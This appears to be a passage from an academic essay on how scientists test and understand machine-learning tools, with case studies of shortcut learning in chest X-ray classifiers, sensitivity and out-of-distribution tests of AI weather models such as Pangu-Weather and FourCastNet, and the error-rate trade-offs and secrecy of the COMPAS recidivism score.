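*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes what scientists lose when they don't notice that a model relies on a shortcut. Its tracking condition requires that a scientific tool respond to the standards of its field, and that scientists be able to establish that it does. A radiologist diagnoses pneumonia from the state of the lungs. If nobody can tell whether a network does the same or relies on the corner marker, the network does not meet the condition, even for patients it diagnoses correctly. Finding the shortcut does not improve the network, but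 it gives scientists back some control, because they now know that the network does not meet their standards.

Zech and colleagues describe a possible shortcut that would be especially hard to find. A pneumothorax is a leak of air into the space around the lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. Many of the NIH X-rays with this diagnosis therefore show a tube, and a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the air. In an emergency department, it might then miss the condition in patients who have not been treated yet, who most need a diagnosis.

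External validation might not reveal that a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest tubes, because doctors at other hospitals use them too. A coarse saliency map might highlight the correct side of the chest, since the tube is usually on the same side as the pneumothorax, and a radiologist would then find the explanation plausible even though the model is dangerous.

A hospital could find the fault by testing the network on X-rays taken before treatment and counting the missed cases separately. It could also edit the tubes out of some X-rays and add them to others, with random edits of the same size for comparison. If the score depends mostly on the tube, the network is unsafe for emergency use, even if its maps look sensible.

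These tests can detect a shortcut only if somebody already suspects it, as with the tube. To find less obvious shortcuts, the hospital needs separate results for each scanner, department and source of patients. It also needs to compare the network with a simple program that uses only where the X-ray came from. If that program does nearly as well, the network's accuracy is poor evidence that it has learned about the disease. Maps and altered images can then help identify further features to test, if the method has already passed tests on networks with planted shortcuts and networks without any.

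How much testing a classifier needs depends on how serious its errors would be. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the seriousness of errors also determines how much accuracy a model can acceptably lose when it moves to a new setting. For a program that sorts old X-rays for an archive, a test on a second collection may be enough. If a program determines which emergency patients a doctor sees first, the hospital should also test whether its doctors notice when the program is wrong.

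## AI weather models and tests of their response to changed inputs

Physics often predicts how the atmosphere will respond to a change and how far the effects will have spread after a few hours, so researchers can often check an AI weather model's response to a changed input against a known answer. No theory predicts how much a pneumonia score should change when one corner of an X-ray becomes brighter. The researchers who tested X-ray networks relied on the common-sense judgment that a metal marker should not affect the score.

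### How a learned model makes a forecast

A conventional weather model solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in steps of seconds or minutes. A learned model usually replaces the equations with a neural network that jumps several hours at a time:

*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = M(*x*(*t*), θ).

Here *x*(*t*) is the atmosphere's state at time *t*, Δ*t* is the step length (often six hours), M is the network and θ stands for its learned weights. To forecast further ahead, the software feeds each output back in as the next input. Huawei's Pangu-Weather model describes the atmosphere with 69 variables, such as wind and temperature at 13 levels, for about a million points on the globe, or roughly 72 million numbers in total. It has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so a 32-hour forecast takes one step of 24 hours, one of 6 and two of 1.

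Engineers train most of these models on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They adjust the weights to make the average error small, and usually don't require the network to obey the laws of physics.

ERA5 comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has run its learned model, AIFS, operationally since 2025. *AICON* (2026) presents an operational global model from the German Weather Service.

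A forecast that misses a storm like Cyclone Xynthia, which killed more than 50 people in Europe in February 2010, gives people no time to leave. A false warning makes people evacuate and close businesses needlessly, and may make them less willing to leave next time. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, call false negatives "the worst type of error for decision-critical tasks".

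If a missed storm is 30 times as bad as a false warning, then under the threshold formula forecasters should issue a warning whenever the chance of the storm is above about 3 per cent. They estimate this chance by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions, and counting how many produce the storm. The estimate can therefore be no more accurate than the model's response to small changes in its input.

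### Tracing a forecast of Xynthia back to its inputs

The simplest saliency maps for X-rays show gradients, which measure how very small changes to each pixel would affect the model's output. Higgs (2026) points out that this technique is closely related to the adjoint methods used in weather science. An adjoint model uses a linear approximation of a physics-based forecast to calculate which changes in the initial weather would most affect a later outcome.

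A physics-based adjoint study of Xynthia already existed, so Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, could compare an AI model's gradients with it. Their model, SFNO, made a 36-hour forecast in six steps. They averaged the kinetic energy (KE) of the forecast wind over the Bay of Biscay and worked backwards with the chain rule:

∂KE/∂X = ∂KE/∂F₆ × ∂F₆/∂F₅ × … × ∂F₂/∂F₁ × ∂F₁/∂X.

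X is the initial weather, and F₁ to F₆ are the outputs of the six steps. The formula leaves out some unit conversions. The calculation takes minutes on one ordinary processor.

The two sets of maps were very similar. Both showed that the storm depended most on a filament of moist air about 40 km wide, stretching from near the Azores towards Portugal. The researchers then changed the initial weather in the direction of the gradients, by at most about 1 metre per second for wind and 1 °C for temperature, which is within the usual uncertainty. This raised the forecast kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s² in parts of the bay, where the original forecast had values above 200. Reversing the changes lowered it by a similar amount. As a control, they shifted the changes 20 degrees west, and the forecast hardly changed.

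The gradients also revealed two likely faults. The forecast winds near the ground depended on conditions high in the atmosphere, and the researchers knew of no physical reason for this. The model also relied heavily on geopotential, roughly the height where the air reaches a given pressure, and this partly masked the influence of other variables. When the researchers changed the initial weather, the storm's pressure responded less than it had in the physics-based study. They suggest that the model may not have learned consistent links between its variables.

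This was not apparent from SFNO's accuracy. Its typical error for kinetic energy over the bay was 58 m²/s², compared with 82 m²/s² for ECMWF's physics-based model, although the comparison may have favoured SFNO because errors were measured against ERA5.

The evidence is limited partly because Xynthia was in SFNO's training data, though it made up only 0.01 per cent of the samples. The two studies also used different variables and grids, so the researchers could compare the maps only by eye. Adjoint models are reliable for only a few days, after which their linear approximation becomes inaccurate. AI gradients can go beyond five days, which Baño-Medina and colleagues count as an advantage, but there is no adjoint result to check them against at that range.

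### Disturbances with known consequences

Another approach is to invent a simple disturbance whose effects physicists already understand. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They started from the average weather of a season, x̄. Left alone, the model would turn this average into something else, so they subtracted that drift at every step:

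*x*(*t* + 1) = N(*x*(*t*)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + *f*.

N is Pangu-Weather, and *f* is an optional constant push, such as steady heating. With no disturbance, *x* stays at x̄, so any change must come from the disturbance.

When Hakim and Masanam added local disturbances to the model's input, the effects spread gradually, much as in the real atmosphere. They had expected the model to fail by producing immediate global effects, because nothing in its training prevents a change over the Pacific from affecting Europe one time step later.

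| Disturbance | Response of Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|
| Weak heating of the tropics, 0.1 °C a day | Waves spread towards higher latitudes and grew for 20 days |
| A trough of low pressure over the western Pacific in winter | Storms with fronts developed, and smaller ones followed behind them |
| A low-pressure area with no wind | Wind blew inwards, then turned to circle the low within about 6 hours |
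| A weak low over the subtropical Atlantic in summer | A hurricane formed, but only if the low was deep enough and the air was moist |

The low without wind was an especially hard test, because such a low almost never occurs in the real atmosphere outside the tropics. After one hour, air in the model was moving towards the centre at about 5 metres per second, and after three hours at about 10. The wind had also turned clockwise by then, as expected from the Earth's rotation in the northern hemisphere. In the hurricane test, lows shallower than about 5 hectopascals (hPa, a unit of air pressure) did not intensify. When the researchers removed all water vapour, a low that had previously grown into a hurricane quickly died out.

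These results are good evidence that the model has done more than memorize past weather maps, which a high average score could not have shown. But Hakim and Masanam did not run a physics-based model on the same disturbances, so they could check only the kind of response and its rough size. A model could pass these tests while making every hurricane 20 per cent too weak, an error that could determine whether forecasters issue a warning.

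### Whether tiny errors grow fast enough

Pangu-Weather did much worse when the disturbances were tiny. In the real atmosphere, scientists believe, very small errors grow explosively in storm clouds, spread to larger scales and ruin any forecast after about two weeks. This is the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model. They ran five forecasts from slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021 and measured how far the winds *u* (west to east) and *v* (south to north) drifted apart:

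DKE = var(*u*) + var(*v*).

DKE stands for difference kinetic energy, and var is the variance across the five forecasts. The initial differences were as large as the real uncertainty about the weather in one set of runs and a thousand times smaller in the other.

With the tiny differences, ICON's DKE rose sharply within hours. Pangu-Weather's grew by a factor of only 3.1 in three days, similar to its growth with the large differences (2.3), and ended up about 100,000 times smaller than ICON's. Yet the typical wind forecast error was between 4.6 and 4.9 metres per second for every set of runs, with Pangu-Weather's slightly lower than ICON's.

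In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig repeated the test with six AI models. They checked for six signs of the butterfly effect, including errors that first grow where it rains and a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however good the observations. Some models gave different results on a graphics processor (GPU) than on an ordinary processor (CPU).

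| Model and processor | Fast early growth | Growth where it rains | Forecast limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON (physics-based) | Yes | Yes | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather; Aurora | No | No | None |
| FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a CPU | No | No | None |
| FourCastNet on a GPU; GenCast | Weak | No | Unclear |
| NeuralGCM on a GPU | Yes | No | About 17 days |
| GraphCast on a CPU | Yes | No | About 17 days |
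| GraphCast on a GPU | Yes | No | About 15 days |

When GraphCast ran on a GPU, its early error growth was the closest to that of the physics-based model, but the errors grew all over the map and not particularly where it was raining. Selz and Craig conclude that numerical noise caused the growth, probably because GPUs round numbers more coarsely. A model can therefore have roughly the right sensitivity for the wrong reason. Discovering this required what Creel calls run transparency, because the noise depended on the processor.

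Selz and Craig attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data. The errors in ERA5 and similar weather records are about a thousand times as large as the changes made in the experiment, so the records contain no examples of what such small changes do. Training a network to minimise its average error also favours giving nearly the same forecast for nearly the same input.

How much this matters depends on the use. Forecasters currently start with much larger uncertainties, which grow by a different process that the AI models reproduce fairly well. Selz and Craig see no sign of harm to everyday forecasts, though they say rare situations, such as heavy storms over a continent, might be different. Even with realistic uncertainties, Pangu-Weather's DKE in the 2023 experiment was only about half of ICON's after three days. An ensemble that spreads too little will tend to underestimate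 the chance of an unusual storm, which is a problem when forecasters must issue a warning at a 3 per cent chance.

A scientist who used Pangu-Weather to study the limits of forecasting would make a far worse mistake, because its results imply that there are none. But this judgment rests on a comparison with another simulation, since nobody can rerun the real weather with a tiny change. The 2025 paper *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* presents a more optimistic view of how far ahead forecasts can go, and Selz and Craig themselves refer readers to an alternative view by Vonich and Hakim.

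### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

Sun and colleagues asked whether a model trained on data with only weak cyclones can forecast strong ones. They trained the original version of FourCastNet from scratch five times on each of five selections of ERA5, producing 25 models. They tested these models on 20 of the strongest tropical cyclones of 2018–2023, roughly those of Category 5. The central pressure of all 20 storms fell below 970 hPa, and lower pressure means a stronger storm.

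| Samples removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, but storms somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, with all strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| All with tropical pressure below 988 hPa (also a quarter) | Storms stopped growing or weakened |
| The same, but only in the western Pacific or the North Atlantic | Storms intensified, but less than with all the data |

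The control, which removed data at random, showed that the smaller amount of data was not the cause. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a single day. The versions trained without strong cyclones produced 255 forecasts of Lee, and in all of them the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days. An official who estimated probabilities by counting forecasts would have put the chance of a Category 5 storm at zero. Because zero is below any warning threshold, the official would not have issued a warning, even if they considered a missed storm a million times worse than a false alarm.

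The average scores did not show this. All the versions in this comparison forecast global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones about equally well. They also predicted the paths of the strong cyclones about equally well, because paths depend mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

The training data still included storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those of strong tropical cyclones, but these storms get their energy differently and did not improve the forecasts. Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did improve them. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, models trained without any strong cyclones from that region did about as well as models trained on all the data.

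Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law. In a mature cyclone, the pressure that pushes air inwards roughly balances the forces that push it outwards:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + *f*V.

Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the speed of the wind around it, g the acceleration due to gravity and *f* the strength of the Earth's rotational effect. ERA5 follows this rule, but the forecasts did not within about 200 km of the centre. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes similar results from two other AI models, whose storms looked realistic but violated the balance near the centre.

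However, the versions of FourCastNet trained on all the data broke the law about as badly as those trained without the strong cyclones. The check found a real fault, but it could not distinguish a model that can forecast Category 5 storms from one that cannot. A model that satisfies this law might therefore not be safe either.

Newer models may do better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates probabilistic AI models on tropical cyclones. But average results for cyclones, like those for all weather, can hide poor performance in particular cases. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse when a storm turned suddenly, as Typhoon Khanun did in 2023.

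*Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* covers storms that hit Britain in February 2020. Two AI models predicted surface winds at least as well as the average of a physics-based ensemble, but their errors in physically linked variables were less closely correlated than the ensemble's. A forecaster who notices that such a model has made a storm too weak therefore can't safely assume that the model's other errors follow the usual pattern. Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) conclude that evaluating forecasts of high-impact weather requires physically interpretable tests in addition to general scores.

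### Whether scientists should understand the components

Philosophers disagree about what these models lack. In *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?* (2021), Suzanne Kawamleh criticised the use of neural networks inside climate models. Clouds are too small for most climate models to simulate directly, so scientists approximate their effects with formulas based on physical processes. Kawamleh argued that replacing these formulas with neural networks makes predictions less reliable because the networks do not represent physical processes, and that this is why they often fail in climates unlike those they were trained on.

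Julie Jebeile, Vincent Lam and Tim Räz argued in *Understanding climate change with statistical downscaling and machine learning* (2021) that machine learning lies on a continuum with the statistical methods climate scientists already use, and that both can provide understanding to some degree.

FourCastNet's failure on unseen cyclones is what Kawamleh would expect. But Pangu-Weather learned to require moisture for a hurricane, though nobody programmed it to. So it seems too strong to say that a network cannot represent a process unless a scientist builds the process in.

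O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, propose a more practical standard. They distinguish instrumental understanding (how well a model performs), statistical understanding (how its outputs depend on its inputs) and component-level understanding (which part of the model causes a success or failure). Explanation tools offer at most statistical understanding, because they work from outside the model. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) likewise notes that after-the-fact methods approximate the relation between inputs and outputs without exposing the model's internal structure.

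Climate scientists have long repaired their models by finding the faulty component. In the 1990s, several models simulated ocean heat in the southern hemisphere flowing the wrong way. Peter Gleckler and colleagues suspected the simulated clouds. When they replaced the clouds' simulated effects on radiation with observed values, the heat flowed towards the pole, as it should.

O'Loughlin and colleagues find a similar case in FourCastNet. Its early version became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its developers traced this to the Fourier transform, a mathematical component that caused problems at the poles because it treated the globe as a flat map whose edges join up. They replaced it with a version for spheres, and the new model, SFNO, stayed stable in forecasts of up to a year. Baño-Medina and colleagues later tested SFNO on Xynthia. Gradients might have shown odd behaviour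 near the poles, but would not have shown its cause.

A second example concerns networks that imitate clouds in a climate model. Tom Beucler and colleagues built one network with layers that force it to conserve energy and water, and another without that constraint. The unconstrained network was more accurate in the climate it was trained on, but the constrained one did better when the climate was 4 °C warmer. A third network, which was only penalized in training for breaking these conservation laws, also did well in the warmer climate. The physical constraints therefore helped, but they did not have to be in a separate component. O'Loughlin and colleagues accept this but reply that scientists have a stronger reason to trust a network if they know why it obeys the laws.

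O'Loughlin and colleagues argue that component-level understanding would still be necessary even with better tests of explanation tools, because such tests only compare one set of inputs and outputs with another. They admit that the parts of a climate model interact in ways that are hard to untangle, and that component-level understanding comes in degrees.

Knowing what a model's components do may also be insufficient. NeuralGCM calculates the flow of air with ordinary physics and uses a neural network only for processes such as clouds and rain, so scientists know what its main components do. It still failed to reproduce the butterfly effect. If Selz and Craig are right, the cause was in the training data, so nobody could have found it by examining the components. Examining FourCastNet's components would likewise not have revealed that cyclones were missing from its training data.

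Researchers are now looking for meaningful components in networks that nobody designed to have them. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity inside a model into many separate features, and relates features in GraphCast to the position and intensity of cyclones. Such a correlation does not prove that GraphCast uses the feature to forecast storms. To test that, researchers would have to switch the feature off and see whether the forecast storm changes. David Bau and colleagues ran this kind of test on a network that generates pictures, and found that switching off certain units removed the trees.

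For a forecaster deciding whether to issue a warning, tests of how the model responds to changed inputs are more directly useful than a list of its components. Understanding the components is most useful to people who must repair the model or judge whether it will still work in conditions that nobody can test.

### Storms without a precedent

Physics is the best standard for testing a model's response where the relevant laws are well established and scientists can calculate their consequences, as with wind circling a low-pressure system. For a storm stronger than any on record, forecasters have no observation to compare with a forecast, and the usual standards are weaker.

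Sun and colleagues got round this by leaving real storms out of the training data. But that tests a training method rather than the models that forecasting centres use, which have already been trained on those storms. The method also cannot be used for storms that have not happened yet. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to share the weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but they tested one relatively old model on one kind of weather. They also suggest comparing the extremes an AI model generates with those in a reliable record hundreds of years long. ERA5 is far too short for this, so the record would have to come from a physics-based climate model.

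A later paper, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), cites one study reporting that physics-based models outperform AI on record-breaking extremes. It also cites research on whether AI models could predict Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall from similar events elsewhere, which would be consistent with the finding about cyclones in different oceans.

Scientists can also use an AI model to invent extreme storms. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used gradients to find small changes in the initial weather that would send Fiona west into the United States, as Sandy went in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They found similar storms for four other hurricanes and suggest using the simulated storms to plan for emergencies and design infrastructure.

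If such a storm is possible, a city that ignores it may build its sea walls too low, but preparing for a storm that exists only in the model may waste a great deal of money. The gradients cannot be used to tell whether the storm is possible, because they come from the same model. Running the altered weather through a physics-based model would be a useful check, though such models also approximate clouds and other small-scale processes.

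Forecasters face the same difficulty with less time. They can at least check whether the training data contain a storm of similar strength and type anywhere in the world. If they don't, an AI forecast that the storm will stop growing is poor evidence that people can safely stay at home.

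## The COMPAS recidivism score and the choice between kinds of error

Courts often don't find out whether a prediction of crime was right, because a defendant in jail has little chance to prove it wrong. Weather forecasters soon do, because their predictions don't affect the weather. The best-known tool for predicting crime is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), from the American company Northpointe, now called equivant. COMPAS is opaque mainly because the company keeps the calculations secret, whereas the neural networks in the earlier cases would be hard to follow even if their developers published every weight.

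### What the score predicts

COMPAS estimates the risk of recidivism, which Northpointe's guide for practitioners defines as a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. It uses the defendant's criminal record and an interview to produce a score from 1 to 10, which Northpointe labels "low" (1 to 4), "medium" (5 to 7) or "high" (8 to 10). A second score covers violent crime. As the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) explains, the prediction comes from comparing the defendant with a group of similar people, and is not the likelihood that this particular person will reoffend.

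American courts use COMPAS in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole, according to Rodà (2025). A false positive can keep a person locked up who would not have committed another crime, and a false negative can free a person who goes on to hurt someone.

The questionnaire has 137 items, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of them assess needs, such as housing or treatment, and are not used to calculate the risk score. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that the company disclosed some of the factors in its formula, including education and employment, but withheld the calculations, which it called proprietary.

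### ProPublica's error rates and the maker's reply

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to get the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, and then checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats medium and high scores as predictions of recidivism. These are the results for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants:

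| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that COMPAS was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have had a medium or high score, and white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have had a low score.

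equivant's *Response to ProPublica* blames this conclusion on statistical errors. The company's defence is that a given rating means about the same for both races, as the last row suggests. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder from researchers outside the company, also concludes that ProPublica failed to show racial bias.

The data were also flawed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year samples. This makes the figures in the first and last rows too high. It should matter much less for the second row, which excludes reoffenders, and the third, which includes only reoffenders.

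### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about their numbers, because four quantities in the table are tied together:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who are arrested again.
- FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of those not arrested again whom the tool rated higher risk.
- FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of those arrested again whom the tool rated low risk.
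- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of those rated higher risk who are arrested again.

In a group of N people, *p* × N are arrested again, and the tool rates (1 − FNR) × *p* × N of these as higher risk. These are the true positives. Since PPV is the true positives divided by everyone rated higher risk, each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. The number of false positives is therefore

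(1 − FNR) × *p* × N × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing this by the (1 − *p*) × N people who are not arrested again gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people are arrested again, and the tool rates 350 of them higher risk. Those 350 are 60 per cent of everyone with that rating, so the tool also gives it to about 233 of the 500 people who are not arrested again, an FPR of about 0.47. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The tool rates 210 of the 300 people who are arrested again higher risk, along with 140 of the other 700, so the FPR is 0.20. A higher-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of people who are arrested again, but someone who is not arrested again is more than twice as likely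 to be rated higher risk in the first group as in the second.

ProPublica's counts necessarily fit the formula, which gives a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. If both races had a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3, the false positive rates would have been about 0.49 and 0.30, so the difference in base rates alone would produce a large gap.

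A designer who wants to lower the first group's FPR to 0.20 must also change its PPV or FNR. Keeping the PPV at 0.6 would mean an FNR of 0.7, so the tool would miss 70 per cent of that group's reoffenders. Keeping the FNR at 0.3 would mean a PPV of 0.78, which requires a better predictor than the designer may have. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

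### Where the designers' values come in

The philosopher Justin Biddle argued in *On Predicting Recidivism* (2020) that designers of such tools cannot avoid value choices. According to Sullivan, Biddle finds these choices in selecting the problem, training and benchmarking, designing the algorithm, and deciding how to use it. The formula shows why more data would not remove the choice between kinds of error. If the base rates really differ between groups, somebody has to decide which kind of error may be unequal, and false positives and false negatives harm different people.

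The cut-off between "low" and "medium" is also a value choice. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as predictions of recidivism, the false-positive rates fell to 16 per cent for black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants. Far fewer people were wrongly flagged, but the rate for black defendants rose from about two times the rate for white defendants to about three times. Someone concerned with the number of wrongful detentions would prefer the higher cut-off, but someone concerned with the ratio might not.

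The threshold formula from the first section implies that if wrongly jailing one person is ten times as bad as wrongly releasing one, a court should jail a defendant only when the probability of reoffending is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In Broward County about 61 per cent of men rated "high" reoffended within two years, so that label alone could not justify jail. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. The average man rated "high" is above that threshold, but the average woman is below it, because only 47.5 per cent of women with that rating reoffended. A judge who did not know about this difference would treat the label as meaning the same for men and women.

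The base rate itself depends on the choice of measure for recidivism, and ProPublica and Northpointe both use arrests. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour, that group's base rate rises, and so does the PPV, because more of the people with high scores are arrested. The tool then looks equally accurate for both groups partly because the police treat them differently. The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin argues that such design decisions involve judgments about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment, and that developers currently make them without guidance from the law.

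Koray Karaca, another philosopher, argued in 2021 that judgments about which errors are worse enter even earlier, during training. A learning program adjusts a model's weights to minimize the total loss on past cases, and the designers decide how much each type of error adds to that loss. Karaca gives the example of banks predicting who will repay a loan. A cautious bank counts lending to a bad customer as the worse mistake, while a bolder one counts turning away a good customer as worse. The program will produce a different model for each bank from the same records. The pneumonia project's software similarly chose a new set of rules for each ratio of error penalties.

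Karaca thinks this conflicts with Jeffrey's view that scientists should supply probabilities and leave the values to others. But the bank's model in the example only accepts or rejects. If a model gives well-calibrated probabilities, its designers can train it without deciding how bad each error is, and each user can then choose a threshold. Courts could do this with COMPAS if they knew the reoffending rate for every score. They would still face the conflict between the error rates, because the formula holds at any threshold. Karaca also holds that once somebody has chosen the test data and the measure, how well a model fits the data is a matter of fact, free of social values.

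### The ruling in State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis challenged the secrecy of COMPAS in court. Prosecutors in Wisconsin claimed that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and to driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on every scale, along with a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

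The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a "high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Loomis appealed on three grounds: he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, he had a right to an individual sentence, and the tool took gender into account. An expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

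In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, holding that judges may consider COMPAS within limits. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community. They must give independent reasons for the sentence, and every report with a COMPAS score must carry a written warning about its limitations. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* adds that the justices noted concerns about race and that Wisconsin had not tested the tool on its own population.

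This last gap concerns external validation. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study of a jail in New Mexico, points out that tools like COMPAS need repeated validation because institutions and the people in them change.

A judge can learn from a warning that the score may be wrong, but not in which cases or by how much. The judge who sentenced Loomis said later that he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his findings and would have given the same sentence without it. But a score can corroborate a finding only to the extent that it rests on different evidence. If Loomis's score was high because of his criminal record, the judge counted the record twice, since he had already considered it. To avoid this, he would have needed to know how much the record contributed to the score.

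Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, point out that a judge may have evidence that is not in the database, such as that the defendant has joined a drug treatment programme. A judge who doesn't know how many points the defendant got for age or past crimes can't tell how far the programme should lower the risk estimate.

### An attempt to reconstruct the formula

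Outsiders could not use a tool like LIME on COMPAS because they had only a list of past scores and could not run the program. ProPublica instead fitted a simple formula to the scores, with age in three broad bands. It found that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, even when they had the same age band, sex, criminal record and later recidivism. The formula was in effect an after-the-fact explanation of COMPAS, but nobody could test whether it reflected how the program actually produced its scores.

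Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, think Northpointe's guide misdescribes the COMPAS violent-crime score. The guide gives the score as a sum in which age and age at first arrest each have a fixed weight. If that is accurate, the lowest score at each age should fall along a straight line, because the people with the lowest scores have no record and were first arrested at their current age. They plotted the scores against age and found a curve. By their estimate, the raw score falls more between the ages of 18 and 21 than between 50 and 70.

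ProPublica's formula treated everyone under 25 alike. If the black defendants in that band were younger on average than the white ones, an effect of age would appear as an effect of race. After subtracting their own estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues found that race hardly helped to predict the rest of the score. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. This challenges ProPublica's account of how the score works, but not the gap between 45 and 23 per cent, which comes from counting outcomes. Rudin and colleagues also found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Anyone can understand such a model completely, so transparency does not remove the conflict between error rates.

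Criminal history also explained surprisingly little of the remaining score, so COMPAS may rely more on answers related to poverty, such as how hard it is to find a well-paid job. This result is tentative because the researchers lacked the data on education, work and drug use, and counted charges where Northpointe uses arrests. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, a connection with criminal history became somewhat clearer. Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was "clearly informal", which suggests that the researchers were right about the bend.

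The company added that every agency using COMPAS can see the variables and the scoring process. Defendants can't see them, although they have the most reason to look for mistakes. Rudin and colleagues found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon, who had the lowest possible score for violence. They could not tell whether someone had mistyped his record or the formula had worked as intended. The violent-crime score uses up to 26 questionnaire items. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 23 per cent of defendants will have at least one wrong entry.

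To catch an error in their score, a defendant needs both the values entered and the weights. A list of top features, such as "age" and "prior arrests", would not reveal a typing error unless it also gave those values. Northpointe describes COMPAS as roughly a weighted sum, and for a formula that simple, disclosing the values and weights would be enough to check the arithmetic. Rudin goes further and would replace such tools with interpretable models. To see how errors differ between groups, a court needs follow-up data on many defendants, which an explanation of a single score does not contain.

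### Three kinds of transparency about values

In 2022, the philosopher Rune Nyrup similarly distinguished three kinds of information that people who rely on a model might want. Epistemic transparency covers the uncertainties in a result and the justification for it. Most XAI methods aim at this, as does Betz's proposal that scientists hedge their claims. Retrospective value transparency covers the values that influenced the designers. Prospective value transparency covers how relying on the model is likely to affect things people care about, whatever the designers intended. All three require that someone be able to put the information into words and that it reach the right people in a form they can use.

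Nyrup tests the two kinds of value transparency on three sources of values. The first is problem formulation, which means turning a vague aim into a target that a program can predict. A company that wants to find "good" employees might predict sales figures, which are easy to measure but leave out teamwork. Retrospective transparency works well for problem formulation because designers can usually explain why they chose a target and what they gave up. Northpointe, for example, could explain why it predicts arrests within two years.

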